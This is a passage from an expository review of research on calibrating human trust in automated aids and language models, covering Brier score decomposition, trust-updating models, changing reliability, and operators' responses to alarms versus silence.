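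### Do some people adjust better than others?

Lee and See noted that some people's trust changes a lot when automation gets better or worse, while other people's hardly changes. They hypothesized that trusting people might adjust their trust better. One reason for this hypothesis was a surprising result by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

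*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), by Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso, tested this idea. Its 225 participants used an automated aid to search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons. The aid's reliability fell from 100% to 80% for one group, rose from 60% to 80% for another, and stayed at 80% for a third. Participants who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more strongly to both increases and decreases in reliability.

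This difference disappeared when the researchers manipulated what participants believed caused the aid's errors. They conclude that people who blame an error on something outside the aid learn how its reliability varies between situations. For example, a screener who blames a cluttered bag for a miss has a reason to check cluttered bags herself and keep trusting the aid with tidy ones, while a screener who decides that the aid is simply bad learns nothing about when to use it. If this explanation is right, the trusting participants were gaining specificity as well as resolution. However, sensitivity to change concerns only the slope of trust, so a person can respond to every change and still trust the aid too much throughout, as A does.

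Better calibration may not improve people's work. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, also gave people an aid for screening bags. Over successive blocks, its reliability rose from 80% to 95% in five-point steps for some participants and fell from 95% to 80% for others. How well people's trust was calibrated had little to do with how well they did the task or how many of the aid's failures they detected.

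One possible reason is that the aid was good in every block. If a screener is right 70% of the time on her own and has to choose between her judgement and the aid's, she should follow the aid whether it is right 80% or 95% of the time. Calibration helps when it changes a decision, and following the aid may have been the better choice at all four reliability levels. The differences between levels may also have been too small to notice. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, a review, reports that users respond more to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. So the result is weak evidence against the value of calibration for aids that range from poor to excellent.

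### A skin-cancer study

In one of the larger recent experiments, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed each of 418 members of the UK public 15 predictions from an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up images of the skin. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a score for how dependable the prediction was, and a map of the pixels that had influenced it most. After each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and to estimate its accuracy.

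Participants barely distinguished the three ratings. The correlations between them ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, and the averages were 70 for both trust ratings and 72 for accuracy. People seem to have answered the trust question as if it were about accuracy, which could reassure researchers who worry about units. But participants may also have given the same answer three times because they saw three similar sliders after every case. The result does not show that a questionnaire filled in after a month's work would measure the same thing.

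Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a participant's trust ratings and benchmarks of the AI's actual performance, including its accuracy on the cases that the participant had seen. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set accounted for about 6% of the variation in trust ratings but 31% of the variation in distance from the benchmarks. The researchers take the larger figure as a sign that participants picked up on the quality of the predictions.

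Operator C's case suggests another explanation. If every participant rated the AI at 70 regardless of what they saw, those whose set had an accuracy of 70% would be perfectly calibrated, and those whose set had an accuracy of 80% would be off by 10 points. The set would then account for all the variation in distance, even though nobody had noticed how accurate the AI was. The small 6% figure is better evidence of what participants noticed.

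Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve with experience and found no evidence that it did. Participants had little chance to learn, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. Even with feedback, 15 cases would give only a rough idea of the AI's accuracy, since an AI that is right 70% of the time has about a one in four chance of getting fewer than 9 or more than 12 of them right.

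The information participants received beforehand also made little difference. Examples of confident or unconfident predictions did not reliably change calibration. A warning that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction had some effect on the case ratings, compared with seeing no examples, but no reliable effect on the general trust questionnaire.

### Judging one answer at a time

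A researcher can test whether an operator can tell an aid's right answers from its wrong ones by asking her for the probability that each answer is right. The researcher can score her estimates even if every answer is different, as long as someone eventually establishes which answers were right.

The usual score is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

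Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of answers, *p*ᵢ is the probability the operator gives that answer *i* is right, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Σ means the sum over all the answers. A perfect score is 0, and an operator who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts. Sort the answers into groups, so that all the answers in a group have the same stated probability. Then:

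Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *ō*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) × Σ *n*ₖ(*ō*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

In this formula, *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, *p*ₖ is the probability stated for them, *ō*ₖ is the share of them that are right, and *ō* is the share of all answers that are right. The sums now run over the groups.

The first term is the calibration error, the gap between what the operator predicts and what happens. Statisticians call this term "reliability", but it does not measure the reliability of the aid. The second term is resolution, which measures how much the groups differ in their share of right answers. It has a minus sign because higher resolution lowers the score, and a lower score is better. The last term is outcome uncertainty, which depends only on how often the aid is right.

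For example, an aid sorts 100 invoices, 80 of them correctly, and an operator estimates the chance that each one was sorted correctly. She says 95% for 60 of the invoices, and 54 of those (90%) are right. She says 70% for the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right.

- Calibration error: 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.65)² = 0.0025
- Resolution: 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.80)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.80)² = 0.015
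- Outcome uncertainty: 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16

The operator's Brier score is 0.0025 − 0.015 + 0.16 = 0.1475. A colleague who says 80% for every invoice has no calibration error and no resolution, and scores 0.16. The operator's score is better (lower) because her resolution reduces it by more than her slight overconfidence raises it.

The total Brier score can still favour the person who knows less about the aids. Suppose each of the four aids gives 100 answers, and A, B and C use their estimate for each aid as the probability that any answer from it is correct. Their Brier scores are 0.194, 0.198 and 0.188, so C again has the best (lowest) score. A and B each have a resolution of 0.0125, but their calibration errors of 0.019 and 0.023 are larger. If their estimates were corrected, both would score 0.175, which is better than C's score.

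Murphy defines resolution slightly differently from Lee and See. A has poorer resolution than B under Lee and See's definition, because A's trust varies by only 15 points across aids whose capability varies by 30. The two have equal resolution under Murphy's definition, because both give different estimates to aids that really differ, and A's narrower range counts as calibration error instead. Researchers who report that a group has "good resolution" should therefore state which definition they used.

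In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) give a real case in which the total misleads. They had a small language model state its confidence in its own answers, and trained a separate predictor to estimate from the model's internal state whether each answer was right. They tested both on more than 10,000 answers, nearly all to questions about a given passage.

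The model's own confidence had a Brier score of 0.15, and the predictor's was 0.16, no better than stating the average accuracy every time. The components of the two scores were very different. The model's calibration error was only 0.006, but its resolution was also low, at 0.012. The predictor had a calibration error of 0.07 and a resolution of 0.064.

The predictor was far better than the model's own confidence for deciding which answers to accept. Alves and Vermeersch accepted every answer with a score above 0.5. With the model's own confidence, they accepted almost every answer, and 82% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 80% of all its answers. With the predictor, 95% of the accepted answers were right, and they included 76% of all the right ones. As with B, a simple adjustment can repair a score that is too high or too low, but not one that ranks answers badly.

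Researchers often also report expected calibration error and the area under the curve (AUC). Expected calibration error, which measures only calibration, is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across confidence groups, weighted by group size. AUC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The operator with the invoices has an expected calibration error of 5 points and, if ties count as half, an AUC of 0.69.

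Confidence scores with an AUC of about 0.7 are of limited use for screening out errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by rejecting the least confident answers, a user would have to discard 52% of the correct ones.

### What language models know and what people think they know

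*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) applied these two measures to both people and language models. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw, from the probabilities it assigned to possible responses.

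The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The internal confidence therefore contained information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey. Participants were also much worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

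Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers selected them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A participant who assumed a more typical success rate would have looked overconfident, even if that rate was reasonable elsewhere. The low AUC is harder to explain this way, because shifting every estimate by the same amount doesn't change it.

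In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues kept the answers the same and varied the explanations. Each expressed low, medium or high confidence, and was either long, short or only a statement of confidence. Participants believed the answers more when the explanation was more confident or longer. Longer explanations did not help them spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence. A longer explanation may therefore make operators feel better informed without helping them tell whether the answer is right.

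The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low probability. In this subset, participants had better calibration and a higher AUC, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A specialist who could look up the answer might gain more from the same warning.

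These models are old, but newer ones still have the problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after solving problems. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had an AUC of 0.50 beforehand, no better than chance, and 0.79 afterwards. Operators who assign tasks by first asking a model whether it can handle them may therefore be relying on the less informative rating.

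A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who seems to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same answers when they appeared as the model's own and when they appeared as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's. This suggests that operators could do a simple check by submitting the model's answer as their own and asking how likely it is to be right.

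The most accurate model does not necessarily give the best warnings. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy of 15 models, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, at 0.103. Five models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its odds correctly. *ConfidenceBench* uses the Brier score to measure calibration, but the score also depends on resolution and accuracy. A poor score therefore doesn't show whether a model's confidence needs adjusting, as B's does, or whether the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as C cannot tell the aids apart.

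## Trust in a system whose reliability changes

A calibration curve compares trust with reliability at one moment. Reliability can change later if a sensor fails, the work changes or the supplier replaces the software. Researchers have to ask operators about their trust more than once to find out whether it changes in response.

### What one reading misses

In a driving-simulator experiment published in 2019, psychologists at Ulm University had 31 people supervise an automated car on a motorway. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway and stopped at the roadside. Their mean trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, but returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre. By the seventh, the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. A single questionnaire at that point would not have shown the loss of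 trust or the recovery.

The car also asked the drivers to take over when it reached the limits of its design. Trust dipped after the first request and then recovered. The second request came near the end of the drive, and trust was still falling at the last rating. The car is working correctly when it makes such a request, since it has detected a situation it cannot handle. In a follow-up with 47 people, some learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction and practised the emergency stop. Their trust did not drop significantly when the car later malfunctioned.

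The drivers' trust recovered within one manoeuvre, even though one malfunction in a 23-mile drive would be an alarming rate on a real road. Without a measure of the car's reliability, we cannot tell from the ratings whether that recovery was justified.

The result of a single trust measurement can also depend on when it is taken. Participants in *The Development of Overtrust* went through a simulated 28-day trip while a robot fed their pet. Their mean trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 out of 10 over three weeks, then fell to 3.4 when the robot malfunctioned in the fourth week.

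### A simple updating model

The simplest model of how trust changes is

*T*(next) = *T* + *a* × (outcome − *T*).

Here *T* is the operator's estimate of the chance that the next output is right. The outcome is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. The learning rate *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how far *T* moves towards each new outcome.

Over many outputs, the average outcome equals the system's accuracy. Each observed outcome therefore multiplies the expected gap between trust and accuracy by 1 − *a*. Suppose an update raises a tool's accuracy from 80% to 95% while the operator still expects 80%, and *a* is 0.1. After ten observed outcomes, the expected gap falls from 15 points to 15 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 5. If she learns the outcome of only one output in twenty, the same reduction takes about 200 outputs.

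A higher learning rate closes the gap sooner, but it also makes trust jump about when the system's accuracy is constant.

| Learning rate | Observed outcomes needed to cut the gap to a third | Outputs needed if she learns one outcome in twenty | Standard deviation of settled trust at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | About 36 | About 720 | 5 points |
| 0.1 | About 10 | About 200 | 9 points |
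| 0.35 | About 3 | About 50 | 18 points |

So an operator who adjusts her trust slowly is not necessarily making a mistake. If the system's reliability rarely changes, a low learning rate gives her a steadier and more accurate estimate of it.

The model also predicts that failures will move trust more than successes do. At a trust of 90% and a learning rate of 0.1, a success adds 1 point and a failure removes 9, because the failure is more surprising. Researchers often say that trust is easier to lose than to gain. A higher learning rate for failures than for successes would be better evidence of this than larger drops in trust, which would also occur in an operator who learns equally from both.

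### How people react to single outcomes

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every outcome. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they identified which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they made a choice, saw the suggestion of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

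| First choice | Aid's suggestion | Final choice | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

Trust in the aid fell more when its bad advice led to a wrong final answer than when the participant ignored the advice (5.0 points against 3.7). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the advice was equally wrong in both cases. They also found a contrast effect, in which good advice raised trust more when the participant's own answer had been wrong than when it had been right (1.9 against 1.2). The corresponding difference for bad advice, 5.0 against 4.2, was weaker and could be chance.

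Yang and colleagues consider these reactions irrational, but both may have other explanations. Someone who gives up a right answer to follow the aid probably trusts it more at that moment, and the updating model predicts a larger drop when trust starts higher. When the aid is right and the participant was wrong, the participant also learns that the aid is useful. That may be a reason to trust it more, though not to raise an estimate of its accuracy.

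In matched comparisons, failures moved trust 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as successes. If the ratings can be read as percentages, the updating model predicts ratios in this range for an unbiased person whose trust is between 72% and 76%. At the end of the session, mean trust was 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of reliability. Most of the asymmetry may therefore arise without any bias against failures.

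Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, tested the updating model on 240 students who had classified ships with an automated aid. The aid's accuracy usually changed during the task without warning. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that its next classification would be correct. Their estimates moved towards the true accuracy but lagged behind it, and the latest outcome had a large effect on them.

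A two-speed version of the model fitted best in seven of the eight conditions. In this version, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and uses the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold. The average learning rates were 0.01 to 0.04 for the slow estimate and 0.11 to 0.44 for the fast one, so the 0.1 in the example above lies between the two ranges.

Learning at two speeds can make people react faster to a decline than to an improvement. In one condition, the average learning rates were about 0.03 and 0.35, and the average threshold was about 30 points. With these values, if an operator's estimates both start at 80% and the aid improves, even an unbroken run of successes can raise the fast estimate by only 20 points. That is below the threshold, so she keeps using the slow estimate. If both start at 95% and the aid gets worse, two failures in a row cut the fast estimate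 to about 40%, and she switches to it immediately.

Not everyone learns this way. Among students whose answers clearly favoured one model, the one-speed or two-speed version fit best for only 26% to 61%, depending on the condition, so a group's average learning rate may describe few of its members. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) reports that a decision tree could predict a person's pattern of trust change from personal characteristics with 70% accuracy.

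### When the system gets better

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had 98 people judge whether images contained more blue or orange, with advice from an automated aid. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

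Trust fell after a delay when the aid became less reliable. It also fell when the aid became more reliable, and it did not recover even when the aid made no mistakes. Yet the group whose aid improved gave increasingly accurate answers, which suggests that they were still using its advice.

Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* suggests that people who encountered a poor aid stopped assessing it, and so could not know that it had improved. Participants never learned which answers were right, so even those who kept comparing the aid's advice with their own judgement would have seen only weak evidence that it had improved. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. She agrees with a 50% accurate aid on half the images and with a perfect one on 70%, so even the perfect aid seems wrong to her on 30% of the images.

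In a second experiment, 49 people started with a 70% accurate aid that became perfect by the fourth of six blocks. Their trust rose until the fourth block and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that automation should be about 70% reliable before people start using it. The evidence for that figure is thin, because the researchers recruited this group separately, and in the first block the group trusted its 70% accurate aid less than the earlier group had trusted a 50% accurate one.

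Lack of feedback cannot fully explain why trust fails to follow changes in reliability. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, gave 80 people the correct answer after every image. Those who started with the better aid trusted it more throughout, but neither group's trust changed as reliability rose or fell. With 50 outcomes per block, even a learning rate of 0.03 should have closed more than three-quarters of the gap between trust and reliability in each block.

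The question participants were asked may matter here. The students who classified ships estimated a probability, and their estimates followed the aid's accuracy. Holland and Neyedli's participants gave a general trust rating, which need not follow accuracy. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. An experiment that asked both questions would test whether the question matters.

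Behaviour may also change when trust ratings do not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 people answer before and after seeing an aid's advice, without feedback. Their trust ratings did not change. When the aid disagreed with them, participants became somewhat more likely to switch to its answer as its reliability improved, and less likely as it declined. The difference between these two trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant alone.

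Participants could switch more often with a more reliable aid even if they had learned nothing about its reliability. A more reliable aid disagrees with people mainly when they are wrong, and people are often less sure of their wrong answers.

### Measuring the match during use

Some researchers want to detect a mismatch while the operator is still working. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that keeps two running scores from 0 to 1, one for the user's trust and one for the machine's trustworthiness. If the trust score is above the trustworthiness score by more than a set margin, the system reports over-trust and warns the user to check. If it is below by more than that margin, the system reports under-trust. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps.

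The trust score combines the user's decision to accept or reject each answer (effective weight 0.845) with ratings (weight 0.155). The machine's score starts at 0.925, the language model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. It changes only when a researcher records an event, such as a deliberately inserted fault, and judges how severe it is. Before the severity adjustment, a fault puts a weight of 0.7 on "untrustworthy", 0.1 on "trustworthy" and 0.2 on not knowing.

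Ding and colleagues chose the numbers for events because they gave plausible results in pilot tests, and acknowledge that nobody has validated them. The starting score, which comes from general academic questions, is a more obvious problem. It was higher than every user's initial trust score (0.54 to 0.75), so all 15 sessions opened in "under-trust" before anyone had seen an answer. But the starting score is not evidence that a user who expects less from the chatbot on a legal task is wrong.

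The margins of 0.06 to 0.08 were also so narrow that the system would have intervened at 103 of the 144 steps. Some flags arose only because the machine's score changes before the user sees an answer, while the trust score changes after the user rates it. In one legal session, an inserted fault cut the machine's score to 0.49 while the user's trust stood at 0.88, so the system recorded over-trust in an answer the user had not yet read. At the next step, the user's trust fell to 0.65.

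Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, instead use outcomes as evidence of trustworthiness. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that learns which choice yields the most reward in given circumstances. Theirs uses the details of a case and the opinions of the human and the AI to estimate the best answer, then marks each opinion as trustworthy or not. Its weights come from data, which makes them easier to defend than CRiDiT's.

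The researchers tested the method on records of three earlier experiments. In one, endoscopists had diagnosed bowel lesions with AI advice. Converted to accuracy, the results were 80% for the doctors alone, 85% for the doctors with advice, and 87% for the AI. The best of three bandit algorithms reached 96% and the worst 75%, but a different algorithm was best for each experiment. Each lesion appeared about 17 times on average (8,619 diagnoses of 504 lesions), so some of the improvement may come from recognising repeated cases.

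Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration as the reward a team loses compared with perfect decisions. This measure counts unavoidable errors as misplaced trust. An operator who knows only that an aid is 80% accurate, and sensibly follows it, still gets 20 cases in 100 wrong. The method also needs the correct outcome immediately after each decision, and no operator has yet used its advice.

### When the supplier replaces the model

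Suppliers of AI models may replace them every few months, which leaves operators little time to adjust. Suppose an operator finds out 20 outcomes a month and has a learning rate of 0.03, typical of the slow estimates in the ship experiments. If a new model is 15 points more accurate than the old one, she will underestimate its accuracy by about 7 points on average over the first three months, after which another model may replace it. None of the experiments above replaced one language model with another, so her learning rate is an assumption.

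Announcing a change to the system could help an operator adjust her trust faster, because she can give less weight to what she saw before the change. Researchers also need to know when the change happened. If they pool her ratings from before and after an unannounced replacement of the model, they may mistake a change in the model for inconsistency in her trust.

The live measures also have to adjust when the model changes. If CRiDiT took its starting score from each new model's benchmark result, a better result could immediately move users further into "under-trust", even if the new model did no better on their own tasks. The bandit would have learned when to rely on the old model's opinions, and would need new outcomes to learn when to rely on the new model's.

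An update can also make a model better at one task and worse at another. Suppose the invoice tool improves from 65% to 95% at picking cost centres but drops from 95% to 85% at reading amounts. If it does both equally often, its overall accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. An operator who has a single level of trust in the whole tool will trust it more and check the amounts less, even though they now need more checking. Repeated measurement would reveal this only if researchers asked about trust in each task separately.

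## Responses to alarms and to silence

A warning system's silence is information for operators, as its alarms are, because silence suggests that nothing is wrong. Operators may believe the alarms and doubt the silence, or the reverse, so researchers who study alarms measure operators' responses to each.

Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with alarms from reliance on silence in 2001. His *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) develops the distinction with the example of a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. Compliance means acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds, for example by heating the carburettor. Reliance on silence means acting as if all is well when no alarm sounds, for example by leaving the heat off. Alarm researchers call this "reliance", a narrower meaning than the word usually has in research on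 trust.

Researchers can measure compliance by the share of alarms an operator acts on, or by how quickly she responds. Reliance on silence is harder to observe because it consists of doing nothing. The record is the same whether an operator never looked at the gauges or watched them constantly and found no fault. Experimenters therefore often add a second task, such as steering. If people steer worse during silence, they are probably watching the gauges.

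### One aid, two predictive values

A yes/no warning system has four possible outcomes. It can sound when there is a fault (a hit), stay silent when there is a fault (a miss), sound when there is none (a false alarm), or stay silent when there is none (a correct rejection).

Suppose an aid monitors 1,000 machines, and 50 of them have a fault. Its hit rate is 90%, so it sounds for 45 of the faulty machines. Its false alarm rate is 10%, so it also sounds for 95 of the 950 healthy ones.

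| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Silence | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The aid classifies 900 of the 1,000 machines correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. But its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are real, is only 32% (45 of 140). Its negative predictive value, the share of its silences that are right, is 99.4% (855 of 860).

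An operator who expects the aid to be right 90% of the time has correctly estimated its overall accuracy. But if she applies that figure to each signal, she overestimates the reliability of alarms by 58 percentage points and underestimates that of silences by 9. No single level of trust can match both predictive values, so a researcher who wants to know whether an operator's trust fits the aid has to ask about alarms and silences separately.

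The hit rate is easy to confuse with the positive predictive value. The hit rate is the chance of an alarm given a fault, and the positive predictive value is the chance of a fault given an alarm. Bayes' theorem connects them:

PPV = *hb* ÷ (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *h* is the hit rate, *f* is the false alarm rate, and *b* is the base rate, the share of cases that are faults. If half the machines were faulty, the same aid would give 450 hits and 50 false alarms, and both predictive values would be 90%. In many laboratory experiments, half the trials are faults, which removes most of the difference in predictive value between alarms and silences that operators face at work.

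Faults are usually much rarer in practice, and designers often make alarms more sensitive because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), note that well over half the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions.

### When an operator should comply

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the costs as well as on the chance that it is real. Let *c* be the cost of a needless response and *m* the cost of leaving a real fault alone. If the operator acts on an alarm, her expected loss is (1 − PPV) × *c*. If she ignores it, her expected loss is PPV × *m*. Acting is cheaper when PPV × *m* > (1 − PPV) × *c*, which rearranges to

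PPV > *c* ÷ (*c* + *m*).

If a miss is five times as bad as a needless response, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. The aid's positive predictive value of 32% is above this, so the operator should act on all 140 alarms, even though she knows about two-thirds are false. A silent machine has a 0.6% chance of a fault, which is below the threshold, so she should leave it alone. With this aid, following both signals is the best policy as long as a miss is between about 2 and 171 times as bad as a needless response.

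An operator with well-calibrated trust expects 32% of the alarms to be real, but she loses less by acting on all 140 than by acting on 32% of them. If she picked 45 at random, only about 14 would be real, and she would leave about 31 faults unaddressed. Her losses on the alarms would be about 183*c*, compared with 95*c* for acting on all of them and 225*c* for ignoring them all. Yet in 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found people matching their response rate to the reliability of alarms.

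A compliance rate does not measure trust. An operator who acts on every alarm may know that most are false, and one who ignores every alarm may also be right to do so. If only 10% of alarms are real, ignoring them all does less harm on average than responding to them all, unless a miss is more than nine times as harmful as a needless response. Researchers call the tendency to disregard alarms after many false ones the cry-wolf effect, but they need to know how harmful each kind of error is before they can call it undertrust.

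The threshold assumes that the operator has only the alarm to go on. If she can look at the machine and reliably find any fault, a check is worth making when it costs less than 0.68*c*, the average loss from acting on one of these alarms without looking. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation by Schuler (2024), describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms whose positive predictive value ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants left many alarms unanswered when few were real and they could not check them, but they ignored far fewer when they could check.

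Schuler also pooled data from published experiments. Operators complied with alarms without checking more often as the positive predictive value rose (slope 0.74), and relied on silence without checking more often as the negative predictive value rose (slope 0.89). A rational operator who could not check would switch from ignoring every alarm to acting on every one when the predictive value crossed her threshold. The gradual rise may mean that people match their response rates to the predictive values, or it could come from averaging over people and tasks with different thresholds.

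### Do false alarms weaken reliance on silence?

According to Meyer's analysis, compliance with alarms should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on silence should depend on the negative predictive value. False alarms should therefore make an operator less willing to act on alarms without making her doubt the silences. In the example above, doubling the false alarms lowers the positive predictive value from 32% to 19%, but the negative predictive value only from 99.4% to 99.3%.

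This claim is about what operators should do, but researchers have disputed for two decades whether operators do it, partly because they disagree about what the early results showed. In 2006 Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, reported experiments in which people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an alarm. The imperfect alarms were 67% reliable and produced either extra false alarms or extra misses. Schuler reads the results as showing that false alarms and misses had fairly independent effects. Dixon and Wickens later read them as a sign that false alarms affected how people responded both to alarms and to silence, although their measure of the other tasks was too insensitive to settle the question.

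Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tried again with a better measure in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), which appeared in a journal the following year. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were 60% reliable, one of which gave 32 false alarms and missed nothing, while the other missed 32 faults and gave no false alarms. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

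| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a real alarm | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Agreement with real alarms | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with correct silences | 93% | 92% | 82% |

Misses had no visible effect on compliance, since the group whose aid missed faults responded to its alarms as quickly as the group with the perfect aid. False alarms slowed people's responses, as Meyer's analysis predicts, but they also seemed to affect reliance on silence. In silent trials without a fault, the false-alarm group tracked the target worse than the perfect-aid group, even though neither aid ever missed a fault. The reported statistics imply a very large difference, about 1.9 standard deviations, but the estimate is rough because each group had only eight people.

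The spillover appeared only in how well people did the other task, not in how often they agreed with the aid when it was correctly silent. The false-alarm group agreed with 92% of correct silences and the perfect-aid group with 93%.

Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The aid with false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and the interruptions themselves may have disrupted tracking.
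- False alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may have lowered people's trust in the aid as a whole.
- People may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready to judge the next alarm.

People may have tracked worse because they were checking the gauge before an alarm came, rather than because they distrusted silence. An alarm came in nine trials out of ten and only 56% of alarms were real, so they had good reason to watch the gauge. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because checking early should have made people respond faster, but they responded more slowly.

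Other experiments have found spillover too. Rice (2009) had people search aerial photographs for weapons with aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance on silence a little. Misses reduced reliance on silence a lot and compliance a little, so the spillover went in both directions.

Schuler's evidence that responses to alarms and to silence are not independent includes a 2014 experiment that Meyer himself worked on. In it, 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. A red or green cue appeared before every image, and students learned after each answer whether they had been right, so misses were as easy to notice as false alarms. The researchers compared each student's answers with and without the cues, because someone who says "no target" after a green cue might have said so anyway. The green cues made students less inclined to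 report a target when 95% of the red cues were right, but had no significant effect when only 75% of the red cues were right, although the green cues were right 90% of the time in both conditions. Changing the accuracy of the green cues did not significantly change how students responded to the red ones.

The equally visible cues count against the idea that false alarms make people rely less on an aid's silence only because false alarms are more noticeable. Another possible explanation is that people particularly fear missing something, so any sign of a poor aid makes them more cautious when it is silent. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that compliance fell by about a quarter when the positive predictive value dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance on silence fell by about as much when the negative predictive value dropped only from 98% to 93%.

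That greater sensitivity to misses may be reasonable. When the reliability of silence drops from 98% to 93%, the chance that a silence hides a fault rises from 2% to 7%. If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a needless response, an operator should respond whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%, and so should accept silence at 98% but not at 93%. Caution about misses does not explain why false alarms would also reduce reliance on silence.

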